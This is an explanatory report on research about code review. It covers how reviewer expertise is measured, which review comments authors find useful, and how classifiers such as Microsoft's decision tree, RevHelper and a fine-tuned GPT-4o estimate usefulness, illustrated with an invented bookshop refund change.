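# Reviewer expertise and the usefulness of code review comments

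## What happens in a code review, and what can reviewer expertise mean?

In a code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program, normally before the change becomes part of the program. Reviewers look for mistakes, for code that later programmers will struggle to read, and for better ways of doing the same job. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, date the formal version of the practice to 1976, when Fagan described inspections in which a group met and went through code line by line. Those meetings took a lot of time. In most teams, reviewers now read small changes separately, when it suits them, and write their comments in a shared tool. Researchers call this lighter practice modern code review, and Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, found 139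 papers on it from 2019 or earlier. Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, report that more than 50,000 people at Microsoft reviewed code with such a tool in January 2015.

The natural choice to review a code change is someone who knows the code, and many researchers have studied whether such people write more useful comments. The answer depends on what "knows the code" means, and researchers have defined it in several ways.

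### One change, from submission to merge

In an invented example, an online bookshop keeps its refund rules in `refunds.py`, a file of Python code. Customers who return part of an order get back the price of the books but none of the postage, and the shop now wants to refund a fair share of the postage too. Ruth, a developer, adds fourteen lines that divide the price of the returned books by the order total and multiply the postage by the result.

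Ruth, the author of the change, uploads it to the review tool with a short description and names Daniel as reviewer. The tool notifies Daniel and shows him the old and new versions of the file with the differences marked. On GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, Ruth's submission is called a pull request. Gerrit, an open-source review tool, and CodeFlow, Microsoft's internal one, use other names for the same thing.

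Daniel highlights the line with the division and writes, "What if the order total is zero?" A review comment is a remark like this, attached to a line or passage of the change. He leaves a second one further down, asking why Ruth used price and not weight.

Ruth had not thought of a zero total. She adds a check for it beside the division and uploads a second version. Bosu and colleagues call a comment like Daniel's first one a change trigger, because an edit followed at or close to the commented line. Ruth answers his other question in the tool and leaves the code as it was. If she is then asked which comments helped her and picks only the one about zero, that comment counts as useful, and the review's usefulness density (useful comments divided by all comments) is one half. Researchers cannot ask a code author about each of a million comments, so large studies replace the author's judgment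 with a stated substitute, often whether the comment was a change trigger.

Daniel reads the second version and approves it. In CodeFlow he would set his status to "signed off"; in Gerrit he would give a score between −2 and +2. Ruth then merges the change into the shared code that runs the shop's site. Daniel could also have rejected the change or asked for more work, which would have started another round. Teams differ in when they require a review. For *Code Reviewing in the Trenches*, MacLeod, Greiler and colleagues watched four Microsoft teams for a week each and surveyed 911 developers. Almost all teams required a review before merging a change, but a few made exceptions for trivial changes, and some reviewed changes after the merge.

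A coding agent could have written Ruth's fourteen lines. A coding agent is a program, built on a large language model, that takes a written instruction, reads a project's files, edits them and runs the tests. A pull request is agent-authored if an agent wrote most of its code, whether it was opened from the agent's account or Ruth's.

### Five kinds of expertise

Daniel didn't need to know the bookshop to ask about a zero total. Programmers learn early to check for division by zero, so a competent stranger would have asked the same thing, drawing on general development experience. Petre and Wilson (2013), in *PLOS/Mozilla Scientific Code Review Pilot*, describe a trial that came close to isolating this kind of experience. Professional developers at Mozilla reviewed software behind published papers in computational biology, a field they did not know. The scientists appreciated the reviews,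 but the developers felt that their unfamiliarity with the field had limited what they could offer. The pilot was tiny, with interviews of eleven developers and four code authors, and it recorded their impressions rather than the faults found.

Knowing the programming language is a separate kind of expertise. Suppose Ruth's function begins `def refund(order, items=[])` and then adds each returned book to `items`. Python creates that list once, when the function is defined, and reuses it in every call that doesn't supply another, so one customer's returned books can turn up in the next customer's refund. Someone who mostly writes Java could miss this and assume that the list starts out empty on every call. Measures of this kind of knowledge are indirect. *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (Rahman, Roy and Kula, 2018) uses a fairly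 close one, library experience, which compares the external libraries a file uses with those in other files the reviewer had recently written, but a reviewer who knows the libraries can still misread the default list.

Project experience covers past work anywhere in the project, including on files other than the one under review. Suppose a separate accounting program collects the shop's refunds every night and expects one record per order. Ruth's change writes two, one for the books and one for the postage. The problem isn't visible in `refunds.py`, but a developer who has worked on the accounting side will see it at once. Researchers count project experience in several ways. For example, the 2024 paper *Improving Automated Code Reviews* measures a reviewer's share of all the commits (recorded sets of edits) in a project and, separately, the share of the project's completed reviews in which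 the reviewer commented.

Changing a file gives a developer more specific knowledge of it. Someone who once fixed the discount rules in `refunds.py` may remember that the order total is calculated after the discount, while each book's price is recorded before it. If the code calculates the postage refund by dividing the prices of the returned books by the order total, a customer who returns an entire discounted order gets back more postage than he paid.

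A developer who has reviewed the file but never changed it may know things that its past authors do not. Perhaps a colleague proposed the same postage rule last spring, and the reviewers rejected it because the shop's payment company refuses a second refund on one payment. Because the proposal was never merged, someone could read every line of the file and every change merged into it without learning of the problem.

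Both of these are kinds of file familiarity, but different people often have them. *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) measured them separately in six releases of two large open-source systems, Qt and OpenStack, using modules (directories of files) instead of single files. A developer's authoring share is the fraction of changes to a module that the developer wrote. To calculate the reviewing share, each reviewed change counts as one, split among its reviewers either equally or by how many comments each wrote. A developer's reviewing share is the sum of their portions divided by all changes to the module. A developer with an authoring share above 5% is a major author, and one with a reviewing share above 5% is a major reviewer.

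Say the bookshop's refund module had forty changes in the past six months. Daniel wrote one of them and reviewed sixteen others, each with one colleague. His authoring share is 1/40, or 2.5%. If reviewers split the credit for each change equally, his reviewing share is 16 × ½ ÷ 40, or 20%, so he is a minor author but a major reviewer. Contributors who mainly review are common. In Qt and OpenStack, 67% to 86% of the developers who contributed to a module, depending on the release, had only reviewed its changes. Between 18% and 50% of these review-only contributors were documented members of the core team.

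In this report, a generalist reviewer is a competent developer who has not changed or reviewed the relevant files before. A newcomer is new to the project or organisation but may be an experienced programmer, while a novice has little experience of programming or reviewing anywhere.

### Why studies can disagree

Daniel's colleague Agnes wrote ten of the forty changes and reviewed none. A researcher who defines expertise as authorship would call Agnes the expert, while one who counts reviews would choose Daniel. If Daniel's comments turn out to be more useful, the first researcher will report that expertise goes with less useful comments and the second will report the opposite, even though both counted correctly.

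Real data can look a little like this. Rahman and colleagues studied 1,116 comments from four commercial systems at one company and called a comment useful if it led to an edit within ten lines. The reviewer had changed the file before in 46% of the useful comments and 49% of the others, but had reviewed it before in 87% of the useful comments and 85% of the others. These gaps are small, and after further tests the researchers concluded that both kinds of file familiarity matter, though the relationships aren't linear. Library experience showed no significant difference in the direct comparison. Because most comments came from people who had reviewed the file before, a yes-or-no measure leaves few first-time reviewers to compare with the rest.

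Studies also control for different things. Bosu and colleagues compared people who had reviewed a file before with people who had not, and found a large difference in favour of those who had. Turzo and Bosu, in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, fitted a regression to 2,500 comments from Nova, an open-source project, and found no significant link between past reviews of the file and the usefulness of a comment. But the regression compared reviewers who were alike in other respects, including how much code they had submitted to the project. People who have reviewed a file may well write better comments on it, but mostly because they know the project.

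Two measures of project experience had opposite associations with usefulness. In the same regression, reviewers who had submitted more files to the project wrote more useful comments, while those who had been there for more months wrote less useful ones. Turzo and Bosu attributed the second result to casual contributors who had joined years earlier and contributed very little since. The model explained little of the variation in usefulness, so neither result is much help in judging a single reviewer. They also had to leave out the number of reviews a person had done, because it was closely correlated with the amount of code submitted, so some of the apparent effect of coding experience may be due to reviewing experience.

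Another problem with file histories is that files get deleted. *Improving Automated Code Reviews* measures experience across the whole project, partly on the grounds that file-level counts are often inaccurate after deletions. If the bookshop deletes `refunds.py` and moves the rules to a new file, Agnes may appear to have no experience with code she wrote.

### Reviewers are not chosen at random

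The code authors whom MacLeod and colleagues studied chose reviewers who knew the code or were responsible for it, and sometimes people who ought to learn it; some teams let reviewers volunteer. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) cites earlier studies in which code owners, roughly the people with the most past work on the code, were usually assigned to review changes to it. A GitHub project can also use a file named CODEOWNERS to list whom the site should ask to review each part of the code. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025) reports that the people listed did more reviewing after their project adopted the file, so a long record of past reviews may partly reflect these automatic requests. Invited reviewers can also decline or fail to respond, and *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) treats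 their experience as one possible influence on whether they take part.

All this makes it hard to tell whether expertise causes good comments, even where the two are linked. Suppose that experts and generalists are equally good reviewers, and that 70% of anyone's comments are useful on a troublesome change, where there is more to find, but only 50% on a routine one. Authors tend to send troublesome changes to experts, so 80% of the experts' comments are on those changes, compared with 20% of the generalists'. The experts' usefulness density is then 66% and the generalists' is 54%, and the twelve-point gap is due entirely to which changes each group reviews.

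The bias could just as easily run the other way, if experts get changes so intricate that even they can only ask questions. Causation may also be reversed, with people who comment well getting more invitations to review and so building up the long record that a researcher later counts as expertise. And Ruth may edit a line only because the file's owner asked her to, which makes the comment a change trigger whether or not it improved anything.

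Research on scientific peer review has the same problem. *Causal Effect of Group Diversity on Redundancy and Coverage in Peer-Reviewing* (2024) treats a reviewer's expertise as a confounding factor, a variable that affects both who reviews a paper and what the review contains. Researchers can adjust for such factors if they have recorded them. In code review, the most important one to record would be the difficulty of the change, which the number of lines or files indicates only roughly.

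Random assignment also accounts for unrecorded factors. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports randomised experiments on software that suggests reviewers, and relies on chance to balance factors such as the complexity of the change and the expertise of those involved. However, the experiments compare experimental conditions with each other, so they don't isolate the effect of expertise. Measuring that effect would require randomly assigning similar changes to expert and generalist reviewers.

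### Usefulness to the author is one aim among several

Daniel's question about price and weight didn't improve Ruth's code, and she judged it not useful. But because he asked it, a second person in the shop now understands how the postage refund works. Teams also want code review to spread knowledge in this way. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey of 873 programmers at Microsoft, 44% named finding defects as their first motive for review, 8% named passing on knowledge, and others named team awareness or shared ownership of the code.

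These aims can conflict when an author chooses a reviewer. A team that chose reviewers only for their usefulness density would send everything to senior experts. MacLeod and colleagues point out that this takes the experts away from other work, can delay the review, and leaves junior colleagues with fewer chances to learn. Although their results favoured experienced reviewers, Bosu and colleagues recommended including inexperienced ones, together with at least one or two people who know the code.

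## Which comments do authors find useful?

Authors most want comments that catch functional faults, meaning mistakes in what the code does when it runs, but they get few of them. These made up about 13% of the comments that authors classified at Samsung and about 10% of a sample from the open-source project Nova. Most of the others were questions or remarks about documentation, style and structure. Developers disagree about how much those help, and they disagree most about questions. Microsoft developers saw little use in questions that reviewers asked only to understand the code, while open-source developers rated such questions about four out of five for usefulness.

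### Authors rating comments on their own changes

Bosu and colleagues interviewed seven developers from four Microsoft projects for half an hour each. They asked each developer to rate randomly chosen recent comments from reviews of the developer's own changes as not useful, somewhat useful or useful, give a short reason and choose a category from a printed list. The developers rated 145 comments, almost 69% of them as useful or somewhat useful. Even if the ratings were all independent, the margin of error would be seven or eight points either way, so the developers' reasons are more informative than the percentage.

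Most comments about functional faults got the top rating. The developers also valued comments about missed cases, where code handles ordinary input but fails on unusual input. Daniel's remark about an order total of zero is an example, even though he phrased it as a question. Developers who were new to a team appreciated advice about which designs to follow, how the team likes its code written and which APIs to use (an API is the set of functions that one piece of software offers to others). A developer with ten years on the team would presumably have found the same advice less useful.

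Authors found comments on style and structure less useful. More than 60% of the "somewhat useful" ratings went to comments about documentation, the visual layout of the code, its organisation, or a different way of solving the problem. Some interviewees rated nit-picking comments, such as those about indentation, names and typos, as useful and others as only somewhat useful, because the code works without these fixes but is easier to maintain with them.

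The developers saw no use in false alarms (reports of problems that don't exist), praise, or questions that a reviewer asked only to understand the code. They also gave the lowest rating to remarks about future work that the author had no prospect of acting on soon. A few of these remarks were about old code that happened to be in a file the author had changed.

In *Using a Balanced Scorecard to Identify Opportunities to Improve Code Review Effectiveness*, Hasan, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) repeated the interviews with fourteen developers at Samsung's research institute in Bangladesh, who rated 410 comments on their own changes as useful or not useful. The results mostly agree with Microsoft's. The Samsung developers wanted to hear about defects, missing input checks, unusual cases and redundant code. They did not want false alarms, points the team had already settled, or layout problems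 that an automatic checker could have found.

They also rejected comments that proposed a solution the author disagreed with. An author can be wrong to disagree, which is a weakness of letting authors judge comments. The same weakness affects counts of false positives. *Towards Automated Classification of Code Review Feedback to Support Analytics* (Turzo, Faysal and colleagues, 2023) classed a comment as a false positive if the author called it invalid, or if the author neither changed anything nor agreed to do so later. By that definition, 8.6% of the comments on source files in its sample were false positives, but some of those could be correct warnings that the author ignored.

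Hasan and colleagues later collected more ratings through a web form. Code authors rated 81% of the roughly 2,000 comments in the combined set as useful, well above Microsoft's 69%, even though the Microsoft figure includes the lukewarm ratings. But the three Samsung projects that supplied most of the comments ranged from 73% to 82%, so the gap between the two companies isn't much larger than the gap between projects within Samsung.

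### What open-source developers want from a review

For *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, Turzo and Bosu emailed a survey to 4,188 people who had submitted at least five changes to OpenDev, the open-source community that was formerly called OpenStack and includes Nova. They received 160 usable responses, about 5% of the emails delivered. People who care about code review were probably more likely to answer.

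Respondents were asked what makes a code review useful and could give as many answers as they liked. Finding defects was the most common answer (44%), followed by improving code quality (43%), appropriate language and maintainability (28% each), knowledge sharing (25%) and better design (24%). The figure for defects is uncertain because the same table lists 126 respondents as naming "defect finding", which would be 79% of the sample, but defects rank first either way. Developers with more than ten years' experience were the most likely to mention defects.

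The respondents described appropriate language as criticism that is constructive, respectful, easy to understand and backed by concrete examples. One reported praising something, suggesting a change and then praising again, to avoid undermining the author's confidence. Another wrote that "it's not only about what was written but also how it was written". Kononenko, Baysal and Godfrey found a similar list in a 2016 survey of 88 core developers at Mozilla. According to Turzo and Bosu, the Mozilla developers also wanted reviews to find defects, share knowledge, arrive on time, and be clear, thorough and constructive. Respect, appreciation of good work, better design and maintainability were new in the OpenDev answers.

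Most developers surveyed for *Demystifying Code Snippets in Code Reviews* (2023), a study of OpenStack and Qt, liked comments that contained code, and they wanted the code to be concise, correct and executable. A comment about a real fault can still waste the author's time if it doesn't make clear what is wrong. *Investigating the Understandability of Review Comments on Code Change Requests* (2025) points out that earlier work on usefulness had often overlooked clarity.

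Turzo and Bosu also asked the respondents to rate sixteen kinds of comment in two ways. Respondents first gave each kind one to five stars based on a short definition. They then saw screenshots of 32 real comments, two of each kind and unlabelled, and rated each out of ten as if they had written the code. The researchers halved these scores to match the five-star scale. Separately, they sorted their random sample of 2,500 Nova comments into the same categories to see how common each one was. The table lists eleven of the categories, ordered by the average of the two ratings.

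| Kind of comment | Rating of the definition (out of 5) | Rating of the examples (out of 5) | Share of Nova comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong functionality | 4.50 | 4.26 | 0.5% |
| Validation (checks on input) | 3.81 | 4.50 | 3.7% |
| Logical error | 4.51 | 3.71 | 2.3% |
| Different solution | 4.12 | 3.88 | 8.5% |
| Question | 4.08 | 3.89 | 13.6% |
| Design discussion | 4.07 | 3.66 | 3.6% |
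| Documentation | 3.83 | 3.63 | 33.3% |
| Organisation of the code | 3.62 | 3.74 | 7.7% |
| Naming | 3.11 | 3.75 | 3.5% |
| Praise | 2.99 | 3.07 | 4.2% |
| Visual layout | 3.12 | 2.71 | 3.9% |

The order is only approximate, and differences of two or three tenths of a point mean little. Logical errors ranked first when respondents rated the categories from definitions but tenth when they rated examples, while validation rose from eighth to first. Each category had just two examples, so one trivial example could lower a category's rating, and Turzo and Bosu suspect that some respondents saw the logical errors they were shown as minor.

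The ratings also don't cover the vague or mistaken comments that authors can receive in real reviews. Turzo and Bosu chose examples that stated clearly what they were about and showed the relevant code, and they left out false alarms because they considered them useless.

### How rare are comments about functional faults?

In the manuscript of their 2024 journal paper, Turzo and Bosu write that 19% of the Nova comments concerned functional faults, but the rows for these faults in their table add up to 9.68%. The three functional categories shown above account for 6.44% of the comments. Faults in how the code interacts with other software, in its use of resources such as memory, and in timing account for the other 3.24%.

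The manuscript's table has no row for one functional category, problems with supporting libraries and their configuration, but adding it would not bring the functional share to 19%. The listed categories cover 90.56% of the comments, and another 4.24% fitted no category. This leaves 5.2% for false alarms and support problems together, so the functional share could be at most 14.9%, even with no false alarms. Adding the comments that proposed a different solution would bring the total to 18.2%, which may be how the 19% arose, but Turzo and Bosu's own scheme puts those comments under refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

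A related count also supports the lower figure. Turzo and colleagues drew 2,500 comments from Nova over the same period and set aside 672 that were not about source code. Of the remaining 1,828, 13.13% (240 comments) were functional, which is 9.6% of the original 2,500. The share would be much higher only if many of the excluded comments, on things like commit messages and configuration files, had also been about functional faults. About one comment in ten is therefore the better estimate for Nova, not far from Samsung's 13%.

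Documentation is by far the largest category, with a third of all comments in the table. Turzo and colleagues found that documentation made up 21% of comments on source files alone, so many of the documentation comments were probably about commit messages and other text outside the code.

### Praise, style and tone

Praise and comments on visual layout received the lowest ratings in the OpenDev survey, but respondents also disagreed about them the most. The ratings for visual layout had a standard deviation of about 1.5 on a five-point scale, so many people must have rated such comments well above or well below the average of 2.9. Developers at Samsung were similarly divided. Of those who expressed a view on praise, one considered it useful and four did not, while opinion on documentation comments was three to two in favour.

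Layout comments are hardest to justify when a program could have made them. A formatter, which rewrites code to follow a fixed layout, can correct every indent in `refunds.py` faster than Daniel can point one out, but it can't tell that a variable called `amount` holds a percentage. Naming scored only 3.11 when respondents read a definition that mentioned violations of naming conventions, but 3.75 when they saw real examples. Perhaps the definition made them think of pedantry, and the examples reminded them that a bad name can mislead.

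Only 3% of respondents said that appreciation of good work makes a review useful, while 28% named appropriate language. Most authors apparently don't need praise, but many want reviewers to be civil when they report a fault.

### Are a reviewer's questions useful?

The Microsoft interviewees and the OpenDev respondents seem to disagree mainly about questions. Turzo and Bosu list questions, praise and design discussion among the comments that Microsoft developers considered not useful. But Bosu and colleagues report that their interviewees rated discussions of design or new features as useful in most cases. The OpenDev respondents were themselves divided on praise, but their ratings of questions varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.9, among the lowest for any category.

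The two groups may have answered differently because people mean different things by a question. A reviewer who asks "What if the order total is zero?" is reporting a fault, while one who asks "Why price and not weight?" is asking for information. The Microsoft interviewees objected only to requests for information, and rated questions that led them to think of a better implementation as somewhat useful. However, the OpenDev respondents were also given a definition about questions asked to understand the design or the implementation, and they rated it at 4.08, so the wording can't explain the whole difference. Some respondents may still have had better questions in mind, as twelve of them had written earlier in the survey that questions can lead to a better design.

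A more important difference is that the Microsoft developers were rating past questions they had received and had to answer themselves, and they knew whether anything had come of them. The OpenDev respondents were rating screenshots of questions put to somebody else, and it is easier to approve of a question when you don't have to stop work to answer it. They also reviewed other people's code for five hours a week on average, so they may have been thinking partly as reviewers, who need to ask questions.

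The OpenDev respondents ranked questions above comments on documentation, code organisation and naming, so general goodwill towards comments can't fully explain why they valued questions either. Turzo and Bosu suggest that if a reviewer has to ask what some code does, the code probably isn't clear enough. On this view, even a question asked out of ignorance is evidence about the code.

Questions may also be more useful in open-source projects than inside a company. Developers at Samsung often clear up confusion in conversation rather than in the review tool. OpenDev has contributors from more than 700 organisations in 182 countries, and for many of them the written review may be the only practical place to ask. The evidence for this difference is thin, consisting of seven interviews at Microsoft and the opinions of three developers at Samsung, one of whom did find questions useful.

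Developers seem to approve of questions in principle but to be less pleased with many of those they get. Testing this would require asking OpenDev authors to rate the questions on their own recent changes, as Bosu and colleagues did at Microsoft.

### Useful to whom?

Bosu and colleagues asked only authors, because the author decides what to do about a comment and knows best whether it helped. They defined usefulness in terms of the change, which should be free of defects, follow the team's conventions and solve its problem sensibly. A comment that only spreads knowledge is less useful by that definition, and their interviewees agreed. A quarter of the OpenDev respondents named knowledge sharing as something that makes a review useful, but they were describing whole reviews. A review can teach people a great deal even if the author wouldn't pick out any single comment as helpful.

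Daniel's question about price and weight helps him, but Ruth has to spend time answering it. Whether anyone else benefits depends on where she answers. If she replies only in the review tool, a colleague who opens `refunds.py` two years later will probably never see the explanation. If she also adds a line to the file saying that the shop doesn't record the weight of its books, every later reader can find the answer there. The question then also counts as a change trigger, although its wording is the same in both cases.

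Comments about names and documentation also mostly benefit people who aren't there to rate them. Ruth wrote `amount` this morning and knows that it holds a percentage. Agnes may have to change the refund rules next year and could misread it. Some of the Microsoft interviewees considered this later benefit when they rated nit-picking, but an author under pressure to merge a change has good reason to discount it.

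Authors may also differ in what they need. Advice about an API can save a new colleague an afternoon but be useless to a senior one who already knows the API. A reviewer who works mainly with new colleagues could therefore get higher ratings than an equally good reviewer who works with senior ones.

These choices can affect how a company treats its reviewers. Hasan and colleagues designed a score for Samsung that gives a reviewer 10 points for taking part in a review and 15 for each useful comment, and subtracts 2 for each comment that isn't useful. A reviewer who asks a question about unfamiliar code loses points if the question counts as not useful.

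Whether questions count as useful can also decide whether expert reviewers look better than generalists. People who don't know a file have more to ask about it. In the OpenDev data, reviewers who had written more of a file were less likely to make discussion comments, which include questions, relative to functional ones. Suppose that Agnes, who knows the refund code well, writes ten comments on a change: seven that improve it, one question and two false alarms. A generalist also writes ten: five that improve the change, four questions and one false alarm. If questions count as not useful, Agnes has a usefulness density of 70% and the generalist 50%, but if they count as useful, Agnes has 80% and the generalist 90%.

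## How is usefulness measured at scale?

Researchers have three main ways to decide whether a review comment was useful. They can ask the change's author, check whether an edit followed near the commented line, or have an outsider read the discussion and apply written rules. Only the check for edits takes little enough effort to run on every comment a large company has stored. The largest study, at Microsoft, combined this check with other signals in a classifier, a program that sorts comments into useful and not useful. In a small test, the classifier's labels matched authors' judgments for about 84% of comments. Labeling every comment useful would have matched about 78%.

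### One comment, three verdicts

Researchers who count change triggers have to decide how close to the comment an edit must be. In their Microsoft study, Bosu and colleagues tried distances of up to ten lines and settled on one line. Rahman and colleagues used ten lines and attributed that rule to the Microsoft study, although it had rejected that distance.

Outsiders need a rubric that tells them what to look for. *Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?* (Ahmed and Eisty, 2025) describes the one Turzo and Bosu used for their OpenDev comments, which counts a comment as useful if the code author explicitly appreciated it or implicitly acknowledged it. The Microsoft researchers also labelled comments themselves, but relied more on content. They counted a comment as useful if it identified a valid defect and suggested a fix, but not if it asked how the author had tested a component. If the author hadn't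 replied, they checked whether a later version contained the suggested change.

Suppose Daniel highlights the line where Ruth divides by the order total and asks, "Is this total before or after the discount?" Ruth looks it up and realises that the discount makes her formula refund too much postage. She replies "After" and fixes the problem six lines up, where the code reads the total.

Ruth would call the comment useful because it led her to a fault. It counts as a change trigger under the ten-line rule but not under the one-line rule. An outsider who sees a question and a one-word answer may take the comment for a request for information and label it not useful. Another, using Turzo and Bosu's rubric, might compare the two versions of the file and treat the fix as an implicit acknowledgement.

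### How the Microsoft classifier works

Bosu and colleagues began with the 145 comments that authors had rated in interviews. These were too few to train a classifier, so the researchers labelled another 844 from the Azure, Bing, Exchange, Office and Visual Studio projects. They chose reviews with at least two versions of the change and two comments, and counted "somewhat useful" as useful. To test the labels, three researchers independently judged the same hundred comments and disagreed about only three.

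The researchers then recorded eight attributes of each comment: whether it triggered a code change, the status of its discussion thread, how many people took part in the thread, how many comments the thread contained, whether the code's author replied, how many versions the change under review went through, which words the comment used, and its tone.

To find change triggers, a program tracks the commented line through later versions of the file, even if other edits move it up or down, and checks for an edit nearby. Checking only close to the line misses fixes made a few lines away, like Ruth's, while checking farther away picks up unrelated edits. A distance of one line gave the best balance. On the labelled comments, 88% of the change triggers were useful (the rule's precision), and 78% of the useful comments were change triggers (its recall).

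A comment thread in CodeFlow starts as "Active", and anyone in the review can change its status to "Pending", "Resolved", "Won't Fix" or "Closed". Teams use these labels in different ways, but they still help indicate whether a comment was useful. About 80% of the comments in resolved or closed threads were useful, compared with 8% of those marked "Won't Fix".

Comments were useful in 88% of the threads where the code's author wrote nothing, compared with 49% of those where the author replied. Authors often fix a problem without saying so, whereas a reply may be either a thank-you or an answer to a question. Words such as "fix", "remove" and "please" were more common in useful comments, and "why", "which" and "how" were more common in those that were not useful. About 79% of neutral or mildly negative comments were useful, but only 57% of those that the software rated extremely negative.

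An algorithm used these attributes to build a decision tree, a series of tests that leads to a classification. The tree first tests whether the comment was a change trigger. Thread status is the next most important attribute, and the tree also uses the number of comments in the thread, the version the reviewer commented on, and the tone.

The researchers trained the tree on nine tenths of the labelled comments and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until each tenth had been used for testing. They ran the full procedure a hundred times. Average precision was 89.1% and average recall was 85.1%, so adding the other attributes to the change trigger raised recall by about seven percentage points but precision by only about one. The tree misclassified 16.6% of comments.

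These scores probably overstate how well the classifier performs. The researchers themselves labelled 85% of the comments, and when an author was silent, they looked for the suggested change in later versions of the code. The change trigger automates the same check, so it would tend to match their labels even where the author had a different opinion.

### Checking the classifier against authors

A fairer test of the classifier is to compare its labels with developers' own ratings. Bosu and colleagues sent five developers, three of whom they had not interviewed, a list of comments on their own recent changes. The developers rated 97 of the 125 comments as useful. The classifier labelled 91 of those 97 as useful and missed 6. It also labelled 14 other comments as useful, for a total of 105.

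| | Classifier: useful | Classifier: not useful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author: useful | 91 | 6 | 97 |
| Author: not useful | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Total | 105 | 20 | 125 |

Precision is 91/105, or 86.7%, and recall is 91/97, or 93.8%. Accuracy, the share of all comments on which the classifier and the authors agreed, is (91 + 14)/125, or 84%. A program that always answered "useful" would be right about 97 of the 125 comments, or 77.6%, which is eight fewer than the classifier.

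It is weak at identifying the comments that authors didn't find useful, which a team would most want to find. It identified only 14 of the 28, and with so few comments, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

The earlier test gave a much better result. Bosu and colleagues don't report how many not-useful comments the tree identified there, but their precision, recall and error rate imply that about two thirds of the labelled comments were useful and that the tree identified about 80% of the rest. A fall from 80% to 50% is unlikely to be due to chance if the ratings were independent, although one or two unusual raters among the five could have caused it. A fall would also be expected if the researchers' labels were closer to the classifier's rules than to the code authors' opinions.

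### From single comments to usefulness density

Bosu and colleagues ran the classifier on about 1.5 million comments from 190,050 reviews and found a usefulness density of 65.5%. The five projects were close together, from 63.3% for Exchange to 68.6% for Azure. (The project figures add up to only 1.45 million comments, but the density is about the same with either total.)

Density also fell as the number of files in a change rose, perhaps because reviewers skim large changes and then ask questions or raise false alarms. It was 70% for source code and 65% for build files, which tell the computer how to assemble a program. For make files, one kind of build file, it was 53%. The researchers suggest that reviewers pay less attention to such files and find the effects of changing them harder to judge.

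Classification errors can shrink real differences between reviewers. Suppose one reviewer's true density is 80% and another's is 60%, and the classifier labels 94% of useful comments and 50% of the others as useful, the rates found in the check with authors. The first reviewer would score about 85% (0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 50%) and the second about 76%, so the gap would shrink from twenty points to nine. With the error rates from the earlier test, it would shrink to thirteen.

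The overall figure of 65.5% is uncertain for the same reason. Correcting it with the error rates from the earlier test gives a true density of about 70%, close to what authors said in interviews. Correcting it with the rates from the check with authors gives 35%, which is hard to believe because those same authors rated 78% of their comments as useful. The classifier is probably better at identifying not-useful comments than the 14 out of 28 suggests, but how much better is unknown.

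Classification errors can also create apparent differences between reviewers if they affect some more than others. Someone who knows `refunds.py` might write "Use the undiscounted total", and Ruth would make the edit without replying. A generalist might ask Daniel's question, which would start a longer thread and lead to the same fix. The classifier would be more likely to count the first comment as useful, so it could favour reviewers who know the files even if both comments helped equally. Bosu and colleagues acknowledge that such a pattern would distort their results, and although they had no reason to expect one, they had no evidence against it.

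### Predicting usefulness from the comment itself

The Microsoft classifier works only after a review, because it relies on what the author did. Rahman and colleagues wanted to warn reviewers before they posted a weak comment. When a reviewer submits a comment, their program, RevHelper, predicts whether it will be useful from its text and the reviewer's past work. One textual measure is the number of words the comment shares with the changed code, which was somewhat higher for useful comments.

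RevHelper correctly classified 66% of the 1,116 comments that the researchers used to develop it. Labeling every comment "useful" would have been correct for 55.5%. Most of the improvement came from data on the reviewer's experience, since a version that used only the text reached 56.6% and one that used only experience reached 65.4%. Because RevHelper relies on experience to predict usefulness, researchers can't cite its predictions as evidence of a link between reviewers' experience and the usefulness of their comments.

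RevHelper correctly classified 65.0% of 366 comments it had not seen before, while labeling every comment "useful" would have been correct for 71.6%. Rahman and colleagues point out that some simpler competing programs, built from the Microsoft study's keywords and tone, labeled almost every comment useful. RevHelper did identify 29% of the not-useful comments, but it also wrongly flagged many useful ones.

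Ahmed and Eisty used only the text of the comments, because a new developer or project has no record to draw on. They tested many methods on three public sets of comments, each with its own definition of usefulness. Rahman and colleagues' set uses the ten-line rule. In the set from Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, a comment counts as useful if a developer clicked "Done" to show they had acted on it. The OpenDev set uses Turzo and Bosu's labels.

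The best method overall was to fine-tune GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, by training it further on labelled comments. The table compares it with the earlier classifiers. The first row includes the two estimates from above, and Ahmed and Eisty's results are calculated from their reported improvements over a baseline.

| Classifier and test | Accuracy of always answering "useful" | Accuracy of the classifier | Not-useful comments identified |
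|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, mostly researchers' labels | about 66% | 83% | about 80% |
| Microsoft, authors' ratings | 78% | 84% | 50% |
| RevHelper, original comments | 56% | 66% | 55% |
| RevHelper, new comments | 72% | 65% | 29% |
| GPT-4o, RevHelper comments | 59% | 63% | 47% |
| GPT-4o, Chromium | 79% | 86% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, OpenDev | 82% | 84% | 26% |

(Ahmed and Eisty list 602 not-useful comments for OpenDev, the same number as for RevHelper. Their 82% baseline fits 448 much better, which would also bring the total to the 2,500 that Turzo and Bosu labelled.)

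Accuracy makes the OpenDev result look better than it is, since a program can score 82% by labelling every comment useful. Several of the other models came close to doing this, including one designed for code review. Ahmed and Eisty therefore prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for a program that always gives the same answer and 1 for a perfect one. GPT-4o scored about 0.53 on Chromium, 0.31 on OpenDev and 0.20 on the RevHelper comments. A much simpler method, which weights words by how distinctive they are, scored within 0.03 of GPT-4o on the RevHelper comments but much lower on Chromium.

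The relationship between comment length and usefulness differs across the three sets. Longer comments were less likely to be useful in Chromium and more likely to be useful in OpenDev, while length made little difference in the RevHelper set. This may be because the projects differ, or because the definitions of usefulness do. A short instruction is easy to mark as "Done", while a long explanation may be more likely to get a reply that an outsider can read as appreciation.

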